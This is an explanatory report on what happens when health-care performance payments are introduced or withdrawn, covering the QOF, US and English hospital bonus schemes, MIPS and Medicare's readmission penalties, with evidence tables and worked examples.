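| Foot check recorded, diabetes | −13.8 | −22.8 |
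| Blood pressure controlled, stroke | −10.2 | −16.6 |
| Blood pressure controlled, heart disease | −8.0 | −12.8 |
| Blood sugar under the loosest target, diabetes | −3.2 | −5.0 |
| Blood sugar under the strictest target, diabetes | −1.9* | −2.1* |
| Flu vaccination, stroke | −3.9 | −3.9* |
| Medicine to prevent clots, heart disease | −0.8* | −1.4* |

Recorded blood pressure control kept falling by about two points a year after the initial drop. These trends are rough because there are only three annual figures before the change and three after it. However, both countries' data cover almost every practice and contain little random noise. Morales and colleagues knew of no other national policy aimed at these indicators and thought local changes were unlikely to explain falls of this size.

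Abolishing the QOF may also have had benefits that the figures don't measure. Scotland brought in new approaches to improving quality at the same time, which may have helped GPs' job satisfaction and recruitment. Doctors may have spent the time they saved on problems the QOF had never covered, but nobody collected data on this.

### The combined estimates

Ho and colleagues combined the results for 31 indicators whose payments had ended. The median was 10.7 percentage points below its expected level after one year and 12.8 points below after three years.

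| Type of indicator | Number | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processes | 7 | −16.0 | −18.0 |
| Complex processes | 7 | −36.6 | −46.1 |
| Intermediate outcomes | 11 | −8.0 | −12.7 |
| Treatments and vaccinations | 6 | −3.2 | −2.8 |

Most of these indicators come from the English and Scottish studies, so the table summarises that evidence and does not independently confirm it. The indicators with the highest scores before payment began had gained least from it, but how far an indicator's score fell when payments ended was not clearly related to how high it had been (correlation of 0.16 at one year). High performance is therefore not a sign that a payer can safely stop paying, although Kontopantelis and colleagues had hoped it would be.

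The indicators that lost payments differed from those that gained them in 2004, so the two sets of figures are hard to compare. Ho and colleagues had data on both events for 14 groups of similar indicators. Recorded care in these groups was 3.8 points above trend one year after payment began, but only 1.4 points above it after three years. It was down 3.9 points both one year and three years after payment ended.

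The loss was larger than the three-year gain. Payment may have left doctors less willing to do the work than they were before. But if care would have levelled off without the money, the payments were adding more than 1.4 points by the third year, perhaps as much as the 3.9 points lost when they stopped.

### Two randomised trials

Randomised trials can separate the effect of ending a payment from the effects of other changes at the same time. Petersen, Simpson and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of Individual Physician-Level and Practice-Level Financial Incentives on Hypertension Care*, randomly assigned 12 US veterans' clinics to pay doctors individually, pay the whole practice team, do both, or pay nothing extra. Doctors earned up to $18.20 for each patient record that met the standards for treating high blood pressure. The researchers' staff, who did not know which clinics were being paid,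 checked 40 randomly chosen records per doctor in each period.

With individual payments, the share of patients whose blood pressure was under control, or whose doctor responded properly when it was not, rose by 8.4 percentage points more than in clinics without incentive payments. The gains from the other two arrangements were smaller and could have been due to chance. None of the payments significantly increased the use of recommended medicines.

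The researchers then stopped the payments and measured performance again after 12 months without further intervention. Doctors who had earned individual payments now scored 9.3 points below unpaid doctors, after adjustment for their scores at the end of the payment period. Much of this gap comes from the adjustment, which makes the loss look larger than the gain. Before adjustment, the median doctor in the individually paid group had fallen by 2.5 points, and the median unpaid doctor had not changed. The unpaid clinics had started the trial with higher scores (86% against 75%), so the adjustment compares doctors who had recently reached a score with doctors who were used to it. Petersen and colleagues report that performance did not fall all the way back to its pre-trial level. Only 55 of the 77 doctors in the main analysis were still taking part.

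The regular reports on each doctor's performance stopped at the same time as the payments, so losing either could have caused the decline. *The impact of removing financial incentives and/or audit and feedback* (Hocking, Wood and colleagues, 2022) tested the two separately in an Australian trial. An earlier programme had raised annual chlamydia testing among patients aged 16 to 29 from 8.2% to 20.1%, using payments of 5 to 8 Australian dollars per test, quarterly feedback delivered in person, education and computer prompts. The researchers then randomly assigned 59 of its clinics to lose the payments, the feedback, both or neither. Each of the 55 clinics that supplied data appears twice in this table, once under payments and once under feedback.

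| | Tested in the year before | Tested in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Payments stopped | 20.2% | 11.7% |
| Payments kept | 20.6% | 14.3% |
| Feedback stopped | 21.0% | 11.6% |
| Feedback kept | 19.9% | 14.5% |

Testing fell in all groups, even in clinics that kept both the payments and the feedback. After adjustment, stopping the payments reduced testing by an estimated 0.9 points, with a confidence interval from a 3.5-point fall to a 1.7-point rise. Stopping the feedback reduced it by an estimated 2.6 points, with an interval that only just excluded zero. If Hocking and colleagues had followed only the clinics that lost their payments, they would have seen a fall of 8.5 points and might have attributed all of it to the loss of payments.

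The British results are less likely to be affected by this mistake because the larger studies had comparison groups. The size of the payments probably also matters. The Australian clinics earned about 820 dollars a year for these tests. Incentives provide less than a tenth of practice funding in their system, a much smaller share than the QOF provided at its height.

### Did care stop, or only the record?

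Critics of the English and Scottish studies argue that doctors kept giving the same care but stopped recording it. Andrew Green of the British Medical Association's GP committee told Pulse that ending payment would not have changed the number of patients having eye screening or epileptic seizures. He is surely right about the seizures, since one of the 12 indicators removed from the English scheme was the share of epilepsy patients recorded as seizure-free.

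Morales and colleagues tested the argument by comparing indicators that are recorded in different ways. British practices create almost all prescriptions electronically, and laboratory results enter the record automatically, so these figures should change only if care changes. A doctor can write a blood pressure reading in free text, where the payment software does not count it, and a care plan counts only if someone ticks a box. In Scotland, the falls were larger for indicators that depended more on manual recording. Medicines and blood sugar control fell by five points or less over three years, blood pressure control by 10 to 19, and the two tick-box indicators by 23 and 40. Morales and colleagues conclude that the abolition probably had only a small negative effect on actual care.

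Measured blood pressure control could fall sharply without any patient getting worse if practices recorded fewer readings. Suppose a practice has 100 patients with heart disease, records a reading for each and finds 85 under control. The next year it records readings for only 85 patients and finds 72 under control, about the same proportion. Its score falls by 13 percentage points, almost exactly the Scottish fall for heart disease. Some of the Scottish fall may also come from more honest recording, because doctors no longer had a reason to round a reading down to the target.

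Still, the laboratory figures show that more than paperwork changed. English practices did fewer thyroid tests and fewer blood sugar tests for people with serious mental illness. It is harder to say whether patients were worse off. Green argued that repeating many of these checks every year was never proven to help, and that a patient whose cholesterol is stable on treatment may not need an annual test. This is a fair defence for some tests, but the 37.5-point fall in blood sugar testing for people with serious mental illness is more worrying because they have a high risk of diabetes.

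Other data could settle more of the dispute. Morales and colleagues recommend looking at prescriptions for blood pressure drugs and admissions for heart attacks. *What Happens When Pay for Performance Incentives Are Withdrawn?* (2018), an interview with Bruce Guthrie, who led the English study, suggests a similar check for contraception. Recorded advice about long-acting contraceptives dropped sharply when payment ended, so researchers could check whether prescriptions also fell or unwanted pregnancies rose.

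### Did payment damage motivation?

If payment crowds out professional motivation, care should fall below its original level once payment stops. A separate English scheme comes closest to this pattern. From 2008 to 2015, the NHS paid practices £2.38 for each newly registered adult they screened for heavy drinking. O'Donnell, Angus and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the introduction and withdrawal of financial incentives*, examined the records of 4.3 million new patients in about 500 practices. Screening did not rise significantly when payment began. It fell at once when payment ended, then kept falling by about 3 patients per 1,000 each month, to below its 2008 level, even though GPs still had a contractual duty to identify heavy drinkers. O'Donnell and colleagues estimate that by the end of 2016 these practices had screened 36,223 fewer patients than they would have if the payments had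 continued.

Kontopantelis and colleagues cite a parallel at Kaiser Permanente, a large US health care provider. After payment ended there, screening fell by 3.1% a year for diabetic eye disease and 1.6% a year for cervical cancer, more than reversing the earlier gains.

Neither case proves that motives changed. English practices may have stopped using the computer codes that had triggered the payment, and alcohol screening is counted only if someone enters a code. Other cases don't show the same pattern. Flu vaccination of people with asthma held steady, the US doctors' performance stayed above its starting level, and the Australian clinics that lost payments were still testing more patients than before the original programme.

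There is little direct evidence on motives. Morales and colleagues cite interviews in which health workers in rich and poor countries said that ending payments had harmed motivation. But in the US blood pressure trial, researchers surveyed doctors every four months about their commitment to the guideline, and *Financial incentives and physician commitment to guideline recommended hypertension management* concludes that the payments may have been too weak to affect it. If so, the payments probably did little to reduce doctors' commitment.

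### Did practices build anything that lasted?

A simpler explanation is that the money bought extra effort each year but did not change how practices worked. This fits the pattern of losses better than damaged motivation does. The largest falls were in complex processes, which usually need a separate appointment and staff time. In his interview, Guthrie said the falls were about 10% where care was already systematic, as for diabetes and heart disease, and large where it was not, as for lifestyle advice. If doctors had stopped caring, the losses would probably have been more even. The Australian trial also supports this explanation, since testing fell even in clinics that kept both the payments and the feedback. Hocking and colleagues suggest that testing had never become routine, or that staff who knew about it had left.

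Gains have lasted better where payment came with other help. Leaving aside cases where a linked payment remained or there had been little gain to lose, Morales and colleagues found three studies in which quality held up after payments stopped. In all three, the payments had been part of a broader improvement programme. One, a Scottish trial, combined them with education and computer tools to reduce dangerous prescribing. We can't tell from these studies which part made the gains last, but a trial of screening for heavy drinking tested the parts separately. It gave some practices payments for 12 weeks and others training and support. Nine months later, only the training and support still had a benefit.

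## Bonuses for hospitals and doctors in the United States and England

An American experiment, an English copy of it, and the national American programme that followed all began paying hospitals between 2003 and 2012, on much the same plan. Their measures overlapped, but the size of the bonus and the help that came with it differed, so comparing them gives some idea of how much each matters. American doctors have had a separate scheme since 2017, under which many spend more on reporting their results than they earn in bonuses.

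### The Premier demonstration

Medicare started the Hospital Quality Incentive Demonstration in October 2003, and Premier, a not-for-profit alliance of hospitals, managed it. About 250 hospitals volunteered and reported about 30 measures of their care for patients with heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia, and for patients having heart bypass surgery or a hip or knee replacement. Most of the measures were process indicators, such as whether a patient with a heart attack received aspirin on arrival.

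The scheme ranked hospitals against each other. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Pay for performance fails to improve mortality rates*, the top fifth earned a bonus of 1 to 2% and the bottom fifth risked a penalty of the same size. The bonuses were small. California Healthline's *Study: Improvements From Pay-for-Performance Small, Costly* reports second-year bonuses of $8.7 million for 115 hospitals, or about $76,000 each.

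Premier told HealthLeaders that its hospitals had raised their quality scores by 18.6%, but scores were also rising at hospitals that published their results without receiving bonuses. An early comparison of 207 of the paid hospitals with 406 that only published their results found that bonuses added only 2.6 to 4.1% over two years, after adjusting for each hospital's starting scores.

Among the paid hospitals, the fifth with the lowest starting scores improved by 16.1% and the fifth with the highest by 1.9%. Part of this difference arose because the high scorers had less room to improve, and some of the low scorers had probably just had a bad year. The pattern is still odd, because only the leaders received bonuses and the hospitals at the bottom had the least chance of winning one. The risk of a penalty, or of looking bad in the published results, may have mattered more to them than the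 bonus.

After five years, hospitals in the scheme had mostly lost their early lead over other hospitals on process indicators. The early gains had been clearest in hospitals that were eligible for larger bonuses, had healthier finances or faced less competition. These findings come from earlier research summarised in the main study of deaths under the scheme, by Ashish Jha and colleagues at Harvard. PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for a single public insurer, reproduces the relevant passages in *Another P4P dud*.

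Jha and colleagues compared 30-day death rates at 252 Premier hospitals and 3,363 others that only published their scores, using records for more than 6 million patients with heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia or bypass surgery. Both groups started with similar death rates of a little over 12%, and over six years the Premier hospitals did no better than the rest. Harvard Gazette's *Paying hospitals to improve doesn't work* (2012) reports no difference even for heart attacks and bypass surgery, where deaths counted towards the bonus, or among the hospitals that had performed worst.

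Arnold Epstein, the study's senior author, blamed small incentives and a lack of emphasis on outcomes. The study only partly supports the first explanation. Hospitals eligible for larger bonuses had done better on process indicators, but Jha and colleagues found no significantly greater effect on their patients' survival. Premier replied that the scheme was designed mainly to improve processes and had "achieved its goal", but accepted that its effect on outcomes was unsettled.

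### The copy in north-west England

In October 2008 the NHS introduced Advancing Quality, a version of the Premier scheme, in the north-west of England, a region of 6.8 million people. All 24 eligible hospital trusts took part. *Investigating the Spillover Mechanisms of Payment Incentives*, a 2025 study of the scheme, describes three outcome measures, including deaths from heart attacks, and 25 process indicators adapted from Premier's. In the first year, hospitals in the top quarter earned a 4% bonus and those in the second quarter earned 2%. For the next six months, hospitals could also earn a bonus by passing a set threshold or by improving the most.

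Sutton, Nikolova and colleagues (2012), in *Reduced mortality with hospital pay for performance in England*, examined deaths within 30 days among patients admitted with pneumonia, heart failure or a heart attack, in the 18 months before the scheme and the 18 months after. They compared these patients with patients admitted for the same conditions to 132 hospitals elsewhere in England, and with patients admitted to both groups of hospitals for six conditions outside the scheme. The second comparison helps to remove the effect of anything that changed survival across the whole region.

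Death rates for the three conditions fell by 1.3 percentage points more than expected (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.1), equivalent to 890 fewer deaths in 18 months (interval 260 to 1,500). Most of the effect came from pneumonia, where the death rate fell by 1.9 points. The reductions for heart attacks and heart failure were 0.6 points each, and either could have been due to chance.

These results were much better than Premier's, and Sutton and colleagues pointed to differences between the schemes. The English bonuses were larger and easier to win. A quarter of English hospitals got 4% and a quarter got 2%, for an average of 1.5%. Premier's average was 0.3% if half of its winning fifth got 2% and the other half got 1%. On that assumption, a hospital with an equal chance of any rank could expect five times as much in England, before counting Premier's penalties.

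Unlike in Premier, hospitals in Advancing Quality passed each bonus to the clinical team that had earned it. The English hospitals also put more into improving quality. According to Cardiovascular Business, they set up new or better data collection systems and gave clinical teams regular feedback, and their staff met face to face to discuss problems, whereas Premier had used webinars.

Sutton and colleagues could not tell which of these differences mattered, or be certain that the scheme caused the fall in deaths. The timing suggests that the meetings and feedback mattered more than the money, because hospitals could not spend a first-year bonus until the year was over. But the prospect of a bonus can also change what hospitals do, and nobody tested the meetings without the bonuses.

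The measures came from a scheme that had not reduced deaths in six years in the United States, so it would be surprising if better scores on them alone had saved so many lives in England. *Examination of the Synthetic Control Method for Evaluating Health Policies* also re-analysed the data using a synthetic north-west, like the synthetic UK in the study of deaths under the QOF, and found that the reduction for the three conditions was no longer statistically significant.

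### The English gain disappears

*Long-term effect of hospital pay for performance on mortality in England* (Kristensen, Meacock and colleagues, 2014) followed the scheme for another two years. Mortality from the three conditions kept falling in the north-west, but between the first 18 months and the next 24 it fell by 0.7 percentage points more in the rest of England. After 42 months, the scheme's remaining effect was a reduction of 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero (the interval ran from a 0.6-point reduction to a 0.3-point increase).

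The difference disappeared as hospitals outside the north-west caught up, perhaps because they were adopting the same practices a little later. If so, the scheme brought forward an improvement that would have happened anyway, as the QOF may have done, but it still saved lives in the first 18 months. The early result may also have been partly due to chance.

The researchers mentioned two other explanations to Medical Xpress (2014). The benefits of paying for performance may be temporary, or they may have faded because the scheme changed its incentives midway. The second explanation would be more encouraging for anyone designing a new scheme, but the data cannot separate the two because the new incentives applied only in the later years.

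Kristensen and colleagues also found that, between the two periods, deaths from conditions outside the scheme fell by 1.2 points more in the north-west than elsewhere, which the early study could not have picked up. Hospitals may have extended their new routines to other patients. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, this would be a case where work on the paid task makes the unpaid one easier. If so, comparisons that treat those other conditions as unaffected understate the benefit. But there were only five unpaid conditions, and an unrelated change in the region's hospitals could have produced the same result.

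### Medicare goes national

The Affordable Care Act of 2010, passed before either the Harvard or the English results were out, required Medicare to extend performance pay to nearly all general hospitals starting in 2012. The resulting scheme, Hospital Value-Based Purchasing, redistributes 2% of hospitals' payments according to their quality scores. Unlike the original Premier scheme, it gives credit for improvement as well as for high performance.

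Suppose the programme has only three hospitals, each with $50 million of Medicare payments. Medicare holds back $1 million from each, which makes a pool of $3 million, and divides the pool in proportion to their scores. If the scores are 20, 30 and 40, the hospitals receive $667,000, $1 million and $1.33 million. The lowest-scoring hospital loses $333,000, the middle one breaks even and the highest-scoring one gains $333,000.

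If all three then raise their scores by half, to 30, 45 and 60, their payments do not change. If only the weakest improves, from 20 to 30, it receives $900,000, which is $233,000 more than before, and the increase comes out of the other two hospitals' payments. So each hospital has a reason to improve whatever the others do, but hospitals as a group cannot earn more by treating patients better. This protects Medicare's budget, but a hospital deciding whether to hire a nurse cannot know in advance how much the improvement will earn.

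Evaluations have found little effect on survival. *Measuring the State Dependence Effect in Hospital Payment Adjustment* describes a 2016 study by Figueroa and colleagues that compared about 2,900 hospitals in the programme with 1,348 outside it. The trend in deaths from heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia did not differ significantly between the two groups. The comparison is imperfect because the hospitals outside the programme were mostly small rural ones, along with those in Maryland, which has its own payment system.

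A later evaluation, *Combined impact of Medicare's hospital pay for performance programs*, avoided that problem by following hospitals in 14 states from 2007 to 2016 and comparing them with their own earlier trends. It covers value-based purchasing together with the penalties for readmissions and for harm acquired in hospital, since all three applied to the same hospitals at nearly the same time. The researchers found no consistent improvement in the care the programmes targeted. Because they had no comparison group, their method would miss a benefit if something else was making care worse in those years.

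| | Premier | Advancing Quality | Hospital Value-Based Purchasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | About 250 US volunteers | All 24 in north-west England | More than 3,000 in the US |
| Money at stake | Bonus or penalty of 1 to 2% | Bonus of 2 to 4% in the first year | 2% held back and shared out by score |
| Who gained | Top fifth | Top half in the first year | Hospitals with above-average scores |
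| Deaths | No effect over six years | Fell by 1.3 points more than expected at first; no difference after 42 months | No clear effect |

### Would larger bonuses work?

Researchers often explain disappointing results by saying that the bonuses were too small. The best evidence for this is that Premier hospitals eligible for more money made larger process gains, and that the more generous English scheme had early success. But factors other than bonus size could explain both results. Those Premier hospitals had more patients with the relevant conditions, so they may have had more practice in treating them, and the English scheme differed in several other ways.

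The QOF's results suggest that money alone is not enough. At its height, the QOF put at stake a share of income roughly ten times as large as the American hospital schemes did, but its gains over trend also faded. Ho and colleagues note that it also offered educational support and used indicators that most doctors accepted. A large bonus can clearly change what doctors record and do, but there is much less evidence that raising a small bonus to a large one produces lasting gains for patients. The reports on these hospital schemes do not include a trial that varied only the size of the bonus.

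### How MIPS pays a doctor

Congress created the Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS) in 2015, and it took effect in 2017. It covers doctors and other clinicians who treat Medicare patients, unless they see very few of them or belong to payment models with substantial financial risk. Medicare gives each clinician a score from 0 to 100 and adjusts their fees two years later. Clinicians who score below a threshold lose up to 9% of every Medicare payment that year, while those who score above it get a bonus. The threshold rose from 15 points in 2018 to 75 in 2022 (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Merit-Based Incentive Payment System*).

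The score combines four categories. ACAAI's *2026 MIPS Final Policies*, a guide for allergists, gives their current weights, and the results in this example are invented:

| Category | Weight | Doctor's result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of care | 30% | 70 out of 100 | 21 |
| Cost of care | 30% | 60 out of 100 | 18 |
| Use of electronic records | 25% | 90 out of 100 | 22.5 |
| Improvement activities | 15% | 100 out of 100 | 15 |
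| Total | | | 76.5 |

This doctor scores 76.5 for 2026 and earns a small bonus throughout 2028. A quality score of 60 instead of 70 would lower the total to 73.5 and result in a small cut. Forty of the 100 points come from using approved software in approved ways and from activities such as joining a clinical registry, so a doctor with full marks in those two categories needs only 35 of the other 60 to avoid a cut.

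The doctor in the example could be a general surgeon. Khullar, Bond and colleagues (2021), in *Time and Financial Costs for Physician Practices to Participate*, put a US surgeon's average revenue at $543,562, with about 21.9% of it, or roughly $119,000, from Medicare's traditional fee-for-service programme. The maximum cut of 9% would cost the surgeon about $10,700 a year. The bonus is harder to predict because it is funded by other clinicians' penalties, apart from an extra fund that rewarded very high scores in the early years. For a perfect score in 2018, the surgeon would have received 1.68% more in 2020, or about $2,000.

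That figure was so low because very few doctors were penalised. Qi, Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2022) studied 205,662 doctors in the 2020 payment year in *Comparison of Performance of Psychiatrists vs Other Outpatient Physicians*. They found that 96.1% received a bonus and 3.1% a penalty. If every doctor had billed the same amount and every penalised doctor had lost the maximum 5%, the penalties would have funded an average bonus of 0.16%. Most of the 1.68% must therefore have come from the extra fund.

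### What the scores measure

If MIPS scores reflect the quality of care, patients of high-scoring doctors should do better. In *Association Between the Physician Quality Score in the Merit-Based Incentive Payment System*, Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues (2021) compared the quality scores of 38,830 clinicians with patient outcomes at the hospitals where they worked. Hospitals whose clinicians scored higher did not have fewer complications after surgery, and in general they did not save more of the patients who had complications. However, where cardiac surgeons had low scores, more patients died or returned to hospital after bypass surgery.

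The study covers only the first year, when clinicians were still learning the system, and a hospital's complication rate depends on many people besides those with scores. Both limits would weaken any relationship that existed, but there are good reasons to expect a weak one even without them.

Clinicians usually choose six of about 200 measures to report, so they can pick those on which they already do well. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether high scores meant better care or a better choice of measures. The chosen measures may also have little to do with a doctor's work. Qi and colleagues found that psychiatrists most often reported the same measures as other doctors, such as electronic prescribing and checking body mass index. Psychiatrists scored about 6 points lower than other doctors after adjustment and were twice as likely to be penalised (6.1% against 2.9%),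 but these results are weak evidence of how well they treat mental illness.

Doctors who report as a group all receive the same score, so a poor performer in a good group gets a good score. Scores also cluster near the top. Shen, Auty and Griffith (2026), in *Are the Best Worth the Wait?*, examined 43,736 specialists who treated US veterans outside Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2021 and 2022. Almost 78% had a quality score of at least 75, and 18% had a perfect 100.

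Medicare also publishes the scores, and a good reputation might bring a doctor more patients even when the bonus is small. But Shen and colleagues found that specialists with higher scores did not receive more referrals, and their patients did not wait significantly longer, as they would if demand were greater. This may be more because people rarely see the scores than because patients don't care about them, since the officials who arrange veterans' appointments don't have to show veterans the scores.

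### The cost of reporting

Khullar and colleagues interviewed the leaders of 30 practices about what it took to participate in MIPS in 2019. Participating cost an average of $12,811 per physician. Staff and doctors together spent about 202 hours on it per physician. Nearly 54 of those hours were the physician's own, enough time to see 212 more patients a year. Nurses and medical assistants spent the most time, largely reviewing records, collecting information from patients and typing it in.

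The sample is small, and only 30 of the 185 invited practices agreed to take part. Costs for the middle half of practices ranged from $2,861 to $17,715 per physician. Where practices could not separate MIPS costs from those of their other reporting, the researchers assigned MIPS a share based on Medicare's share of the practice's patients or income, and used the lowest estimate when in doubt.

Compared with not reporting, the surgeon who reports gains a $2,000 bonus and, at today's rates, avoids a penalty of up to $10,700. The total benefit is perhaps $12,000 or $13,000, about the same as the average cost of $12,811. For a small practice, reporting may still cost more than it brings in. Small primary care practices in the study spent an average of $18,466 per physician, compared with $4,107 for large practices with many specialties, though the study included so few practices that this gap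 could be due to chance.

This may help to explain who pays the penalties now. According to supporters of a bill to replace MIPS, cited in ACOI's *New Bill Replaces Merit-Based Incentive Payment System* (2026), Medicare penalised about half of solo clinicians and 29% of small practices in 2025. Nearly 30% of solo clinicians received the maximum cut of 9%. Some of them probably decided that reporting was not worth the trouble.

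### Doctors with poorer patients

Critics of MIPS expected it to take money from doctors who treat poor patients, because these patients are often sicker and find it harder to follow treatment. Lin and colleagues tested this with 257,548 clinicians who took part every year from 2018 to 2022. About 19% were safety-net providers, those with the highest share of patients on both Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

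Safety-net providers did slightly better overall, with 73.9% earning a bonus in every year against 68.6% of other providers. The advantage came from specialists (72.6% against 64.3%), nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Safety-net primary care doctors did a little worse than their peers (71.8% against 75.7%). The paper describes safety-net specialists as 31% more likely to earn a bonus every year, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when the outcome is common. Based on the unadjusted shares, they were about 13% more likely.

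One likely reason is a correction Medicare added in 2018, which gives clinicians up to 10 extra points for treating patients with complex needs. In 2022 safety-net providers received an average of 6.9 of these points and other providers received 1.5. Safety-net providers scored about 4 points higher than the others that year, so without the extra points they would have scored slightly lower. Specialists may also have gained because Medicare judges them mainly on process indicators, which depend less on what patients do at home.

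In 2022, safety-net providers scored higher than other clinicians but received less money, because the bonus is a percentage of what a clinician bills and they billed less. Their average adjustment was 3.43%, or $1,908, compared with 1.83%, or $2,952, for the others. Lin and colleagues put the total gain over five years at between $300 and $4,000 per clinician. The yearly averages in their data add up to more, about $6,300 for safety-net providers and $10,200 for the rest, possibly because a few clinicians with very high billing raise the average. Even $10,200 is less than Khullar and colleagues' estimate of one year's reporting cost.

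The study leaves out clinicians who dropped in and out of the scheme, who are likely to include many with the fewest resources. It is therefore good evidence that the extra points helped safety-net providers who stayed, but poor evidence that MIPS is fair to all safety-net providers.

### MIPS in late 2026

MIPS remains in force, with the same scoring system, two-year delay between performance and payment, and 9% maximum penalty. On 4 November 2026 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, issued a final rule that ends traditional reporting after 2030. Under traditional reporting, clinicians choose from the full list of measures. From 2031 most will have to use MIPS Value Pathways, which are smaller sets of measures built around a specialty or a condition. CMS had originally proposed to make the change two years earlier.

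According to MDinteractive, a company that helps practices report their results, the threshold stays at 75 points through 2028, and those who use a pathway report four quality measures instead of six. Reporting fewer measures should reduce the work and leave less room to pick flattering ones. The company also says that from 2027 clinicians outside small practices must report at least one of 77 "core" measures, if one applies to them. This replaces a requirement to report at least one outcome measure where available, so the new rule limits clinicians' choice without ensuring that anyone measures what happens to patients.

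Only Congress can abolish MIPS, and two bills would do so. One, introduced in April 2026, would replace it with a Data-driven Performance Payment System from January 2027. According to PALTmed (2026), this bill would freeze the threshold at 75 points and stop using some doctors' penalties to fund others' bonuses. The other, the Patients First Act, had 28 sponsors when it reached the House in July, according to Ripon Advance's *Joyce, Murphy join bipartisan group to unveil reform bill* (2026). It would phase MIPS out over five years. Doctors and their specialty societies would then take the leading role in choosing measures, as Henry explains in *4 huge Medicare pay reforms are part of new bipartisan House bill*. The American Medical Association supports the Act and says that MIPS has imposed heavy burdens "without demonstrable improvements in quality of care". The association represents the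 doctors who pay the penalties, but research on MIPS scores gives little reason to dispute this.

A House subcommittee held a hearing on the Patients First Act in September. Neither bill has become law, and either will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress if it does not pass by early January 2027. *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, suggests that lawmakers may return to wider reform then. Most doctors face an average cut of 2.31% in Medicare's basic rates for 2027, more than a perfect MIPS score added to payments in 2020.

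## Medicare's penalties for hospital readmissions

The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which Congress created in 2010, cuts Medicare payments to hospitals whose patients return too often within 30 days of going home. The program pays no bonuses, whereas Hospital Value-Based Purchasing, which Congress created in the same law, pays back everything it withholds.

A second hospital stay exposes an older patient to infections, medication errors and muscle loss, and Medicare pays the hospital again. Hospitals can prevent some readmissions by checking a patient's medicines before discharge and booking follow-up appointments. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, recommended the penalties in 2008 and evaluated them in its *Mandated report* (2018).

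### How Medicare calculates the penalty

CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* defines a readmission as an unplanned stay within 30 days of discharge, at the same hospital or another that the rules cover, whatever the reason. A heart failure patient who returns with a broken hip counts as a readmission. Penalties began in October 2012 and at first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Medicare later added chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, hip and knee replacement, and heart bypass surgery. The maximum penalty rose from 1% to 2% and then, in October 2014, to 3%.

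For each condition, CMS uses three years of records to divide the hospital's predicted readmission rate, which reflects its own results, by the rate expected for similar patients at an average hospital. A ratio of 1.10 means 10% more readmissions than expected. Since October 2018, CMS has compared each ratio with the median for hospitals that have a similar share of patients on both Medicare and Medicaid, because poorer patients return more often. The penalty is then

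penalty rate = sum over conditions of (payments for the condition × excess of the ratio over the median) / all base payments

and it cannot exceed 3%. Suppose the median ratio is 1.00 for every condition, and ignore a small scaling factor that CMS uses to keep total penalties steady. An invented hospital has these results over three years:

| Condition | Payments | Expected rate | Predicted rate | Ratio | Excess × payments |
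|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | $5 million | 20% | 22% | 1.10 | $500,000 |
| Pneumonia | $3.2 million | 15% | 15.75% | 1.05 | $160,000 |
| Heart attack | $2 million | 15% | 13.5% | 0.90 | $0 |
| Total | | | | | $660,000 |

If the hospital's base payments for all conditions came to $60 million, the penalty rate is 1.1%, with no credit for its good results for heart attacks. Medicare cuts its payment for every admission by that rate for a year, including admissions for conditions outside the scheme. The hospital loses $220,000 on $20 million of annual payments, close to the 2018 average of $217,000 among penalised hospitals.

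The penalty for each excess readmission is large compared with the cost of a readmission. If the $5 million paid for 500 heart failure patients at $10,000 each, the hospital had 10 more readmissions than expected. Over three years of similar penalties, those 10 readmissions cost it $500,000, or $50,000 each, which is five times the price of the original admission. MedPAC puts the multiple at almost 5 for heart failure and over 20 for hip and knee replacement. The multiple is roughly one divided by the expected readmission rate, so it is highest where readmissions are rarest, and it grows as hospitals reduce them. MedPAC suggested in 2013 that the penalty should equal the cost of the excess readmissions, but Congress had not done so by 2018.

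Medicare compares hospitals with each other, so the number penalised does not fall when they all improve. One poor result out of six is enough for a penalty. In 2018 Medicare penalised 81% of hospitals. Nearly half of these lost less than 0.5% of their Medicare payments, and about 6% lost between 2% and 3%.

### The first results

Readmissions fell after Congress passed the law. MedPAC found that between 2010 and 2016 the share of patients who were readmitted fell by 3.0 percentage points for heart attacks, 2.2 for heart failure and 1.7 for pneumonia, compared with an average of 0.7 for conditions outside the scheme. It estimated that fewer readmissions across all conditions were saving Medicare about $1.5 billion a year by 2016, far more than the $556 million it expected to collect in penalties in 2018. In a survey that MedPAC cites, most hospital administrators said the scheme had a "great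 impact" on their efforts to reduce readmissions.

The timing of the fall in readmissions also seemed to support the programme. Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After Hospitalization*, adjusted monthly rates for patients' age and illnesses. Readmissions for the three original conditions were roughly flat until 2010, then began to fall. Hospitals had a reason to act before the penalties started, since the first ones used records from July 2008 to June 2011. But for heart failure, the fall slowed from 0.085 percentage points a month before the penalties to 0.022 afterwards. Hospitals may have made the easy improvements first, or the early fall may have had other causes.

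### Patients the measure leaves out

A patient under observation occupies a hospital bed, often on the same ward as admitted patients, but Medicare treats the stay as outpatient care. The official readmission measure ignores observation stays, both as first stays and as returns. If 22 of 100 patients return in each of two years, but the hospital places 4 of the returning patients under observation in the second year, its readmission rate falls from 22% to 18%.

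*Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* (Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues, 2022) recalculated the scheme's results from 8.9 million hospital stays. It used a difference-in-differences analysis to compare changes in the three original conditions with changes in others, from the 15 months before the law to the period between October 2012 and the end of 2015.

| | Before the law | After penalties began | Change in points |
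|---|---|---|---|
| Official definition, target conditions | 22.14% | 20.65% | −1.48 |
| Official definition, other conditions | 18.24% | 17.11% | −1.13 |
| Observation counted, target conditions | 23.32% | 22.66% | −0.66 |
| Observation counted, other conditions | 18.58% | 17.82% | −0.76 |

By the official definition, target conditions improved by 0.35 points more than the others (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.59). When the researchers also counted observation stays, target conditions did 0.10 points worse than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (interval from 0.14 better to 0.33 worse).

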